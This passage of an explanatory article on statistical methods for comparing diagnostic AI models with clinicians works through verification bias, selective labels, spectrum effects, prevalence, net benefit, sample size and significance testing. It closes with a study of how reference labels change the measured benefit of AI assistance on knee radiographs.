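A fair recheck also covers a random sample of the agreements. If the expert reviews 90 of the 900 and reverses five, about 50 of the 900 are probably wrong. The model's estimated score is then 850 + 60 = 910, or 91%. With a sample this small, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. A useful recheck therefore needs a larger sample, and an expert with better evidence than the first labellers had.

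Laboratory studies handle disagreements between tests differently. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that its researchers retested 62 discrepant results, after which positive agreement rose to 95.3%. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers took the sounder approach and published that count without changing any result, because the third test could be wrong too and they had used it only on disagreements.

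### Patients who never had the definitive test

Biopsies and angiograms are invasive, so doctors reserve them for patients they are worried about. Suppose a clinician with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Everyone the clinician suspects of having it gets a biopsy, but only 10% of the others do.

| | Diseased | Disease-free |
|---|---|---|
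| Suspected, biopsy | 80 | 90 |
| Cleared, biopsy | 2 | 81 |
| Cleared, no biopsy | 18 | 729 |

A researcher who keeps only the records with a biopsy result finds 82 diseased patients and 171 disease-free patients. The clinician suspected disease in 80 of the 82, so the calculated sensitivity is 97.6%. The clinician cleared 81 of the 171, so the calculated specificity is 47.4%. Statisticians call the bias from leaving out patients without a biopsy result partial verification bias.

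Begg and Greenes devised the usual correction. Among the cleared patients who had a biopsy, 2 of 83 had the disease. Applying that rate to all 830 cleared patients gives 20 with the disease and 810 without it. The 170 suspects need no adjustment, so sensitivity is 80 out of 100 and specificity is 810 out of 900. Both match the true figures.

The correction is valid only if, among patients who received the same call, having a biopsy was unrelated to having the disease. Suppose instead that doctors had chosen the 83 cleared patients who looked most ill, and eight turned out to be diseased. The correction would then estimate 80 missed cases and a sensitivity of 50%. Some researchers weight patients instead. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI that reads prostate scans, specifies that verified patients will receive more weight if they were less likely to be verified, as men with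 low radiologist scores are. In the example, each cleared patient with a biopsy would count ten times, which gives the same result. Weighting has the same weakness if doctors chose whom to biopsy using information that the records omit.

Corrected estimates can also change a lot when they depend on a few patients. If one of the 83 had been diseased instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 89%, and with three it would be 73%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. They also found a published study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical screening test. One missed case among the verified women would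 have lowered it to 70%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends verifying a random share of the negatives, which would solve most of this. Without that, researchers may have very little information about the negatives. In the paper's prostate screening study, men had a biopsy if any of three tests was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative tests, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged something on his scan.

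#### Who gains from the gaps

A model run on the same 1,000 records also has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Truth for both | 80% | 90% |
| Clinician, biopsied patients only | 97.6% | 47.4% |
| Model, biopsied patients only | 80% | 90% |
| Clinician, patients without biopsy counted as disease-free | 97.6% | 90.2% |
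| Model, patients without biopsy counted as disease-free | 80% | 88.6% |

The clinician's measured sensitivity is almost 18 points higher than the model's because the clinician's suspicion determined which cases of disease were found. If researchers use only the biopsied patients, the clinician's specificity is very low, so a study that reports overall accuracy would put the model ahead. Counting patients without a biopsy as disease-free, a tempting shortcut with old records, removes that disadvantage. The model flags about 14 of the 18 diseased patients whom the clinician wrongly cleared and nobody tested, and these correct flags count as false alarms. The bias then favors the clinician on both sensitivity and specificity. If a model's alerts had determined who was tested, the bias would favor the model in the same way.

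A related bias, which statisticians call differential verification, arises when researchers verify everyone but by different methods. Suppose all 170 suspects have a biopsy and the 830 cleared patients get a phone call that detects only half of the disease among them. The clinician's apparent sensitivity is then 80 out of 90, or 89%. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined a study of a simple elbow test for fractures, in which patients with a positive result were meant to get an X-ray and the others a phone call. However, 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. Using their results to correct the figures lowered the negative predictive value below the 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the test. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard.

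#### The selective-labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. We can find out whether a defendant would skip the court date only if the judge releases them. If a model would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to show whether the model was right.

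The contraction method relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others, such as doctors who order tests more readily. Suppose two doctors see similar patients. One tests 400 of 1,000, and the other tests 200 of 1,000 and finds 60 cases of disease. The model ranks the first doctor's 400 tested patients by predicted risk, and the researchers keep the 200 with the highest risk. If 75 of those have the disease, the model has found more disease than the second doctor with the same number of tests, and nobody had to guess whether an untested patient had the disease. The method needs patients to reach doctors more or less at random and doctors to differ a lot in how readily they test.

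Without such variation, researchers can only set limits on the difference in accuracy. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the uncertainty comes from cases in which the person's decision hid the outcome and the AI would have decided otherwise. In the biopsy example, these are the roughly 87 patients whom the clinician cleared, nobody tested, and the model flagged. Among the 253 patients with a biopsy, the model is right on about 58 more than the clinician. If all 87 were diseased, the model would be right on about 146 more patients per 1,000 than the clinician. If none were, it would be right on about 29 fewer. This range includes the true difference, which is zero in this example, but it also includes a very large advantage for the model.

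Narrowing the range requires assumptions about what the decision-maker knew. A doctor may order a scan because the patient looks grey, which the record may not mention. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A prognostic label records a patient's outcome, which treatment may have changed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with infections would go into septic shock without treatment. Doctors correctly predict 80 of these cases and wrongly predict shock in 70 other patients. They treat all 150, and the treatment prevents shock in 40 of the 80.

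The records now show 60 cases of shock, of which the doctors foresaw 40, so their apparent sensitivity is 67%. Their false alarms have risen to 110 because each patient they saved is counted as one. A model with the same true accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', is later tested on these records and correctly flags 48 of the 60 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. It appears to beat the doctors by 13 points because they acted on their predictions. This error has the opposite effect to verification bias, which raised the clinician's sensitivity.

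Once a model is in use, its correct warnings can be counted as errors because doctors act on them and prevent the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of doctors who respond to a warning of low blood pressure with fluids and hydrocortisone, so the pressure never drops. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* reports that more treatment at the test hospital can also make a model look less accurate, even if doctors there don't use it.

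Treatment decisions can also make a prediction come true. If doctors withdraw life support from 50 comatose patients because they expect no recovery, all 50 will die and all 50 predictions will look correct, even if five of the patients would have woken. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, 2026) addresses a problem of this kind in predicting neurological recovery. Independent experts guessed the outcomes that treatment decisions had hidden, and the evaluation kept these cases apart from those with known outcomes. Models with similar AUCs on the known cases gave quite different probabilities for the uncertain ones, so comparing AUCs alone would have missed the difference. The experts' guesses may also be wrong, but keeping the two groups separate prevents readers from mistaking those guesses for known outcomes.

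### Measuring accuracy without a trusted label

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, collected 51 statistical methods for studies in which some patients did not receive the gold-standard test. They also reviewed methods for studies with no gold standard, including latent class models and composite reference standards.

A latent class model treats each patient's true state as unknown and infers it from the pattern of several imperfect test results. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight possible patterns, and so seven independent proportions. If the tests err independently, there are also seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), which is the most that seven proportions can determine. Allowing each pair of tests to share mistakes, separately in diseased and disease-free patients, adds six more unknowns,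 and the data can no longer determine them all. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains that researchers must then impose restrictions, for example that the reference standard never gives a false positive. The FDA objects that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracies, and asks for a range of results. The method is therefore weakest where shared mistakes are likely, because if a prediction model and two radiologists all misread the same shadow, the latent class model will tend to count their shared answer as correct.

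A composite standard combines several tests by a fixed rule that leaves out the model, and the choice of rule determines which mistakes remain. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, with independent mistakes. Counting a patient as diseased if either test is positive gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90%. Requiring both to be positive gives 49% and 99.8%. With the first rule and a prevalence of 10%, nearly half of the positive labels are wrong. In the typhoid example, mistakes that the new test shared with the first reference affected the result much less when a composite was used. They raised the new test's apparent sensitivity only from 52.5% to 53.2%, but both figures are far below the true 80%. Using the same composite in every study would make the results easier to compare, but it would not make the estimates correct.

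Researchers can also keep the experts' disagreement instead of forcing a single label. If seven of ten experts call a scan positive, a positive answer earns 0.7 of a point and a negative one 0.3. Alternatively, researchers can check how close the model's probability is to 70%. Both methods stop a 6–4 vote from counting as much as a 10–0 vote. But they require ten readings per case, and a 70% vote is not a 70% chance of disease, since a biopsy would come back positive or negative. More seriously, a model gets the best possible score by matching the experts' votes, including their shared mistakes. A model that detects something all ten experts missed loses points, so this kind of scoring cannot show that a model is more accurate than the experts who supplied the votes.

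## How the choice and number of cases shape the result

Even with perfect labels, a model that is more accurate than clinicians on one set of patients can be less accurate than they are on another with a different mix of cases. The number of cases matters too, because a lead of a few cases in a few hundred may be due to chance.

### Where the cases come from

A consecutive sample has the same prevalence and the same mix of mild, severe and puzzling cases as the hospital, so any measure computed on it applies directly to similar patients there. But labelling it is laborious, because when one patient in twenty has the disease, 95% of the labelling goes into people who don't have it.

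A case-control study avoids this by sampling people with the disease and healthy people separately, for instance 200 people from a cancer clinic and 200 healthy volunteers. The researchers set the prevalence themselves, and the two groups may differ in many ways besides the disease. In a nested case-control study, both groups come from one fully listed population, so the researchers know how many people each sampled person represents.

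Enriching a sample with difficult cases can bias the comparison, because a case can be difficult for clinicians but not for a model. In the 400-record example, the clinicians found 80% of the diseased patients, so they would miss 100 out of 500. Suppose a team builds a demanding test from those 100 patients and 100 of the 400 the clinicians found. On this set, the clinicians' recorded sensitivity is 50%. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, its sensitivity is still 95%, and its lead grows from 15 percentage points to 45. Other clinicians who read the same cases afresh would probably score between 50% and 80%, because cases that mislead one clinician often mislead others.

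### Clear-cut cases

Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why. Many diseases are diagnosed by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Every measurement has some error, so a person whose true value is 7.1 can easily fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, while a person at 15 almost never will. Measured accuracy therefore depends on how many of the people in the study are close to the cutoff.

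In simulations where 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when everyone came from one continuous population. When the population consisted of two well-separated groups, as in many case-control studies, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

In an invented example, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another report evaluated the same test in the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. For these patients, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and a 50% chance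 using the second's. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so adjusting for prevalence does not remove the error.

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias", because a test's performance really does vary between groups of patients. For example, among people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, a positive exercise test was 17 times as likely in those with coronary disease as in those without it, compared with 3.8 times as likely among people with higher pressure.

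Leaving out doubtful cases can remove a large part of the ordinary range of cases. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, researchers tested a random sample of the population for antibodies, then excluded everyone with an intermediate result on the reference test to show how this affects measured accuracy. The exclusion removed 241 of 856 observations (28%).

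Clear-cut cases raise the measured accuracy of both the model and the clinicians, and they shrink the gap between the two. Suppose 100 of the 200 diseased patients in the 400 records are so obviously ill that nobody misses them. The model's ten misses and the clinicians' 40 must then all be among the other 100, where the model's sensitivity is 90% and the clinicians' is 60%. The gap is 15 points on the full set, 30 on the harder half and zero on the easier half. The size of a reported gap therefore depends partly on how many easy cases the researchers included.

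### The same accuracy in ordinary practice

Half of the 400 patients have the disease, a far higher proportion than in most clinics. Suppose the model and the clinicians each keep the same sensitivity and specificity when tested on 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease.

| | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found (of 500) | 475 | 400 |
| Diseased patients missed | 25 | 100 |
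| False alarms (of 9,500) | 1,425 | 665 |
| Right overall | 8,550 (85.5%) | 9,235 (92.4%) |
| Positive predictive value | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.7% | 98.9% |

The model is more accurate than the clinicians on diseased patients and less accurate on healthy ones. Now that diseased patients are scarce, its overall accuracy has gone from 3.5 points above the clinicians' to almost seven points below, although accuracy within each group has not changed.

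At some prevalence the two must tie. If *p* is the prevalence, the model gains 15 correct calls for every 100 diseased patients and loses eight for every 100 healthy ones, so they tie when

0.15 × *p* = 0.08 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.08 / 0.23, or about 35%. The model is more accurate overall when prevalence is above 35%, and the clinicians are more accurate when it is below. A team that enriches its sample to 50% prevalence and reports overall accuracy has therefore chosen a prevalence at which the model does better.

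The calculation assumes fixed sensitivity and specificity, which is doubtful because of the spectrum effect. In the simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, as the disease became rarer within one continuous population, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by about 30 percentage points across the range. The model and the clinicians would therefore both probably raise fewer false alarms among 10,000 ordinary patients than the table shows. How much each would improve is unknown, so the true tie point could be well above or below 35%.

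### Weighing false alarms against missed disease

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare. Declaring all 10,000 patients healthy would be right 95% of the time, more often than either the model or the clinicians, but would miss every diseased patient. Comparing the extra patients found with the extra false alarms is more useful. The model finds 75 more diseased patients than the clinicians and raises 760 more false alarms, about ten for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. Ten needless blood tests would be a small harm for each cancer caught early, but ten needless operations might not be.

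Net benefit puts this judgement into a formula. It starts from a threshold probability, *t*, which is the lowest risk at which a patient would choose treatment. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. In a group of *n* patients,

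net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 5%, each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a true positive. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means that patients would do better if nobody were treated. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, suggest multiplying net benefit by 1,000 to express it as extra true cases found per 1,000 patients with no increase in unnecessary treatment. The table shows it per 10,000 patients.

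| Threshold | One missed case is as bad as | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 400 | 365 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 317 | 326 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 119 | 234 |
| 50% | 1 false alarm | −950 | −265 |

The two are equal at a threshold of about 9%, where one missed case is as bad as about ten false alarms. The ranking in the last row matches the ranking by overall accuracy, because overall accuracy also counts a missed case and a false alarm equally.

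The table keeps the model's calls fixed, which puts it at a slight disadvantage. Someone who thought a missed case only four times as bad as a false alarm would set a higher threshold for the model, which would then raise fewer alarms and find fewer cases. A full comparison recalculates the model's calls at each threshold but leaves the clinicians' calls unchanged, because their own threshold is unknown.

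Net benefit also depends on prevalence. On the 400 enriched records, at a threshold of 20%, true positives minus weighted false alarms come to 182.5 for the model and 156.5 for the clinicians. The model seems better, but in the population of 10,000 the clinicians' net benefit is almost twice the model's. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* therefore recommends adjusting net benefit when the average risk in a study differs from that in the population where doctors would use the predictions.

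### Weighting a sample back to the population

If the researchers know how they sampled, they can correct for the enrichment by weighting the records. Suppose the 400 records are random samples of 200 from the hospital's 500 diseased patients and 200 from its 9,500 disease-free patients. Each diseased record then represents 2.5 patients, and each disease-free record 47.5. The model's 190 true positives become 475 and its 30 false alarms become 1,425, which matches the table of 10,000. Sensitivity and specificity do not change, because every record in a group has the same weight. The researchers need the weights to estimate overall accuracy, predictive values, calibration and net benefit for the hospital's patients.

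Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested this on BOADICEA, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her genes, family history and other factors. Their full group was 4,377 women in Rotterdam, 163 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. They drew 100 smaller sets from this group, each with 163 cases and 163 controls, and compared each set's results with those of the full group.

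| | Full group | Small sets, unweighted | Small sets, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index (an AUC for outcomes that occur over time) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Observed cancers per expected cancer | 1.69 | 18.38 | 1.68 |

Without weights, the model appeared to underestimate risk 18-fold, mainly because half the women in the small sets had cancer. The C-index was wrong because the controls did not resemble all the women without cancer. The usual way of drawing controls in such a study favours people followed for longer. The weights correct for this by counting each control in inverse proportion to her chance of selection.

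The distortion also affected comparisons. In the full group, including the genetic part of BOADICEA improved the C-index by 10%. In the unweighted small sets, the improvement was 7%, or 4% when the researchers had matched controls to cases on their other risk factors. Matching on something that a model or doctor uses to make predictions removes part of their advantage. For example, matching healthy patients to diseased ones by age would handicap a model or doctor that relies on age.

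Weighting cannot correct for leaving out patients who had no chance of selection. If a team took only clear-cut cases, weighting them will not reveal how the model handles doubtful ones. In an ordinary case-control study, the orthopaedic patients do not represent any known share of the people with sore throats, so there is no correct weight for them. Like the corrections for missing biopsies, weighting also fails if doctors decided who entered the records for reasons that the records omit. De Groot and colleagues note that the data cannot show whether that happened.

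Large weights also magnify the effects of chance and labeling errors. The clinicians' 665 false alarms per 10,000 are estimated from 14 records, with a plausible range of about 330 to 1,000. If one of the 200 records labeled healthy belongs to a diseased patient whom the model correctly flagged, that wrong label adds 47.5 false alarms to the model's total.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose researchers expect a model to have a sensitivity of 90% and want to measure it to within five points either way. They want a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 95%, meaning a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95 studies out of 100. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the formula:

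number of patients = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

SE, the standard error, is the five-point margin divided by 1.96, or 0.0255. Without the prevalence term, the result is 0.09 / 0.00065, or 139 diseased patients. At 5% prevalence, the team would need about 2,800 consecutive patients to find that many. Measuring a specificity of 90% with the same margin takes only about 146 consecutive patients, because nearly all of them are free of the disease.

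A set with 139 diseased and 139 healthy patients would be enough to estimate both sensitivity and specificity, with a tenth of the labels. This is a good reason to enrich when each label requires a biopsy or an afternoon of an expert's time. Enrichment does not bias the estimates of sensitivity and specificity if the team draws patients at random within each group and clinicians made their decisions in ordinary care.

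A test of a model that returns probabilities should measure more than sensitivity and specificity. An older rule of thumb is that such a test needs at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), who repeatedly drew samples from a large dataset to see how six published models performed, in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites similar advice to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each.

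Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept such rules only as a starting point, since precision also depends on how widely the model's predictions are spread. They ask researchers to calculate the number needed for each of four measures and use the largest:

- the ratio of observed to expected events, which shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average;
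- the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predictions is right and below 1 when they are too extreme;
- the AUC;
- net benefit at a threshold that matters to patients.

In two worked examples, the requirements differ greatly between a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19 and one that predicts mechanical heart valve failure.

| | Covid-19 (43% have the event) | Heart valve (1.8% have the event) |
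|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 423 patients | 909 patients |
| Calibration slope | 949 | 9,835 |
| AUC | 347 | 4,252 |
| Net benefit | 407 (30% threshold) | 6,443 (8% threshold) |
| Events in the largest sample | 408 | 177 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers required a more precise estimate of the slope and accepted a less precise estimate of the ratio for the valve model. Still, a sample chosen by the 100-event rule would have been too small for both models.

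To show the effect of testing on too few patients, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of the covid-19 model, each on 100 patients, assuming its probabilities were exactly right. Among patients to whom the model gave a risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from zero to about 30% across tests. With 949 patients per test, the results mostly spread over five to 15 percentage points. Raising the number to 2,137 narrowed the spread only to about five to ten points, so they thought the increase was hard to justify.

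These calculations are sensitive to assumptions made beforehand. When Riley and colleagues assumed in 2021 that the valve model's scores followed a normal distribution, judged by eye from a published graph, the number of patients needed to estimate the calibration slope dropped from 9,835 to 4,555. That distribution implied that 5% of valves would fail, but the real figure was 1.8%. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, from 2026, builds on the formulas by accounting for the expected gain in net benefit from a larger sample.

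A team working from old records often cannot choose the number of cases. It can instead use the size of the existing dataset to calculate how wide the confidence intervals will be, and decide from that whether the test is worth doing.

None of the four criteria concerns the gap between the model and the clinicians, so a set of cases large enough to measure the model's performance well can be much too small to show that it is more accurate than clinicians. *powerROC* (2025), which introduces a web tool for planning these studies, reports that most available software does not calculate sample sizes even for comparing two models.

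### Comparing two raters on the same cases

When the model and the clinicians judge the same 400 records, the cases on which both are right or both are wrong tell us nothing about who is better. Only the discordant cases do. McNemar's test uses these alone. If the model alone is right on *b* cases and the clinicians alone are right on *c*, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a *p*-value below 0.05. The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model and the clinicians were equally accurate.

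The totals of 360 and 346 fix the difference between *b* and *c* at 14 but not their sum. Two patterns show how much the sum matters. In the first, the clinicians' and the model's mistakes overlap as much as the counts allow, because the clinicians never catch a diseased patient whom the model misses and the model never clears a healthy patient whom the clinicians wrongly flag. In the second, their mistakes are independent among diseased patients and among healthy patients.

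| | Mistakes overlap as much as possible | Mistakes unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 330 | 310 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 50 |
| Only the clinicians right | 16 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 24 | 4 |
| Discordant cases | 46 | 86 |
| *p*-value | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 95% confidence interval for the 3.5-point gap | 0.2 to 6.8 points | −1.0 to 8.0 points |
| Cases needed for 80% power | about 740 | about 1,380 |

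The same accuracies, 90% and 86.5%, can therefore pass or fail the usual standard of evidence. Readers cannot tell which applies if a paper reports only those two figures, and adding the four counts would take one line. Even the first pattern is borderline, since an exact version of the test gives p = 0.054.

Power is the chance that a study will detect a gap that really exists. An approximate formula for 80% power is

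cases needed = 7.85 × share of discordant cases / gap²

If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the clinicians', 86 of 400 cases (21.5%) are discordant, meaning that only one of the two is right. Detecting an accuracy gap of 3.5 percentage points then takes about 1,380 cases. A study of 400 would miss a true advantage of this size more often than not.

Testing the diseased and the healthy separately gives clearer results. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the clinicians', the model alone is right in about 38 diseased cases and the clinicians alone in about eight (*p* ≈ 0.00001). Among the healthy, the model alone is right in about 12 cases and the clinicians alone in about 28 (*p* ≈ 0.01). The 400 records are therefore good evidence that the model finds more disease and raises more false alarms than the clinicians, but weak evidence about which is more accurate overall. The overall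 accuracy figure also applies only to a group in which half the patients are diseased.

McNemar's test also treats the clinicians in the study as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much clinicians differ from one another. A small *p*-value therefore supports a claim about those clinicians only.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

A claim that the model is superior requires the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, model minus clinicians, to lie above zero. A claim that it is non-inferior requires only that the interval rule out the model being worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is five points of overall accuracy. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the clinicians', the interval runs from −1.0 to 8.0 points, so the model is non-inferior but has not been shown to be superior.

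Failing to find a significant difference does not show that a model is non-inferior to clinicians. In a study of 50 cases that finds no significant difference, the confidence interval may still include a disadvantage of ten or fifteen percentage points for the model. The number of cases needed to show non-inferiority depends heavily on the margin. If the model and clinicians are equally accurate and disagree on 21.5% of cases, a margin of five points needs about 675 cases and a margin of two points needs about 4,200, so researchers may be tempted to choose the wider margin.

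Teams should set the non-inferiority margin according to its effect on patients. Among 10,000 patients at 5% prevalence, losing five points of sensitivity means 25 more missed cases, while losing five points of specificity means 475 more false alarms. Developers often want to claim both superior sensitivity and non-inferior specificity. In the example, the model's specificity is eight points lower than the clinicians', with an interval from about 2 to 14 points lower, so it fails a five-point margin even though its sensitivity is clearly higher.

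Random label errors shrink a true gap in accuracy between the model and clinicians, as they did when the model's lead fell from 3.5 points to 2.8. This makes superiority harder to establish, but it can make a worse model look acceptable in a non-inferiority study, so carelessness is a greater concern there.

### Using the same cases too many times

A *p*-value is valid only if the team settled the comparison before seeing the answers, so choosing the model's threshold on the test set makes it invalid. Suppose 40 of the 400 records have scores in a range where moving the threshold past any one of them is as likely to gain a correct call as to lose one. Every threshold in that range then has the same true accuracy, but the one that happens to do best on these records will gain four or five cases on average, about a third of the model's lead of 14. The clinicians do not get this advantage, because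 they made their calls once. Riley and colleagues advise settling thresholds with clinical experts and patient groups. Doing so before the test removes the problem.

Matching the model to the clinicians' false-alarm rate, which earlier seemed the fairest comparison, has a similar weakness. A threshold that produces false alarms in 14 of these 200 healthy patients (7%) might produce them in 10% of the next 200. The confidence interval for the model's sensitivity has to include that uncertainty. It is cleaner to set the threshold on separate records.

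The more subgroups a study tests, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If a model and a group of clinicians are equally accurate in 20 separate subgroups, the probability that at least one shows a "significant" difference at 0.05 is 64%. The same problem arises when a study compares ten models with one panel of doctors and names the best one in its title. A simple remedy is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With even two comparisons, the *p*-value of 0.04 above would no longer be significant. Subgroups are also small, so their results are less precise. In a consecutive sample of 2,800 patients, 140 of them diseased, a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the sample would have only about 28 diseased patients, and a sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 11 points either way.

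Several records from one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients, because a model that misreads someone's first scan will often misread the second. If the 400 records came from 200 patients with two each, and the results within a patient had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 267 independent records. The more favourable *p*-value of 0.04 would become about 0.09. Researchers can allow for this by calculating confidence intervals with the patient as the unit, or by keeping only one record per patient. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues keep one record because their sampling method can draw the same woman several times, and even as a control before she becomes a case. They use the case record for anyone who developed cancer and a randomly chosen record for everyone else.

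## Experiments that score the same answers against different labels

Measuring how much wrong labels distort a comparison takes real data, because arithmetic can only show how they might. Some research teams have therefore scored the same answers against two sets of labels, so that the answers cannot explain any change in the score.

### Knee radiographs

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students whether 50 knee radiographs showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged every image twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with advice from an image classifier. In the assisted session the students gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and then gave a final one. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier matched only 35 of the 50 labels, because students would have had no reason to doubt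 a nearly perfect adviser.

The images came from a public repository whose labels grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. The researchers counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased, and left out images with grade 1, which means doubtful osteoarthritis. Against these labels, assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (*p* = 0.002).

One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's answers or the students' answers, and met to discuss their disagreements. They gave grade 1 to 23 of the 50 images, of which the repository had labeled 14 healthy and nine diseased. They could classify the other 27 as healthy or diseased, and they changed five of the repository's labels from healthy to diseased and none from diseased to healthy. On these 27 images, the students scored 78.4% alone and 80.8% with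 assistance, and the gain was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

Most of this drop came from leaving out the 23 doubtful images. Comparing the students' answers before and after the advice shows how many wrong answers the advice corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

| Images and labels | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 doubtful images, repository labels | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
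| Other 27 images, repository labels | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| Other 27 images, panel labels | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

On the doubtful images, the classifier moved students towards the repository's label. This counted as improvement, although the panel could not say whether those knees were diseased. To test the effect of the labels alone, the researchers kept all 50 images. When they counted the doubtful ones as healthy, the benefit of assistance almost vanished (odds ratio 1.02, where 1 means no effect). When they counted them as diseased, the benefit was small and not statistically significant (1.11).

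The panel's labels may be no better than the repository's. The panel members' kappa before discussion was only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the split between healthy and diseased. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so the two sources may use different thresholds. Baltay and colleagues call their standard "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement". A second statistical test still found a small gain on the 27 images (*p* = 0.037). The results show that the measured benefit depends on the labels, but they don't show that the classifier was useless.

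The choice of labels also affects whether the classifier beats the unaided students. The classifier scored 70% against the repository's labels, and the students scored 60.4%. On the 27 images with the panel's labels, it scored 77.8% and they scored 78.4%. Disease was present in 21 of those 27 images, so calling every knee diseased would also score 77.8%. If sensitivity and specificity count equally, the classifier is ahead again, by 86% to 76%, but its specificity was measured on only six healthy knees. None of the students had medical training, so these results are weak evidence of how the classifier would compare with clinicians.

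### Medical calculations

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of whether language models can calculate medical scores, such as a score for bleeding risk, from a written case. Its developers produced the labels partly with older language models. GPT-3.5 matched cases to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the arithmetic.

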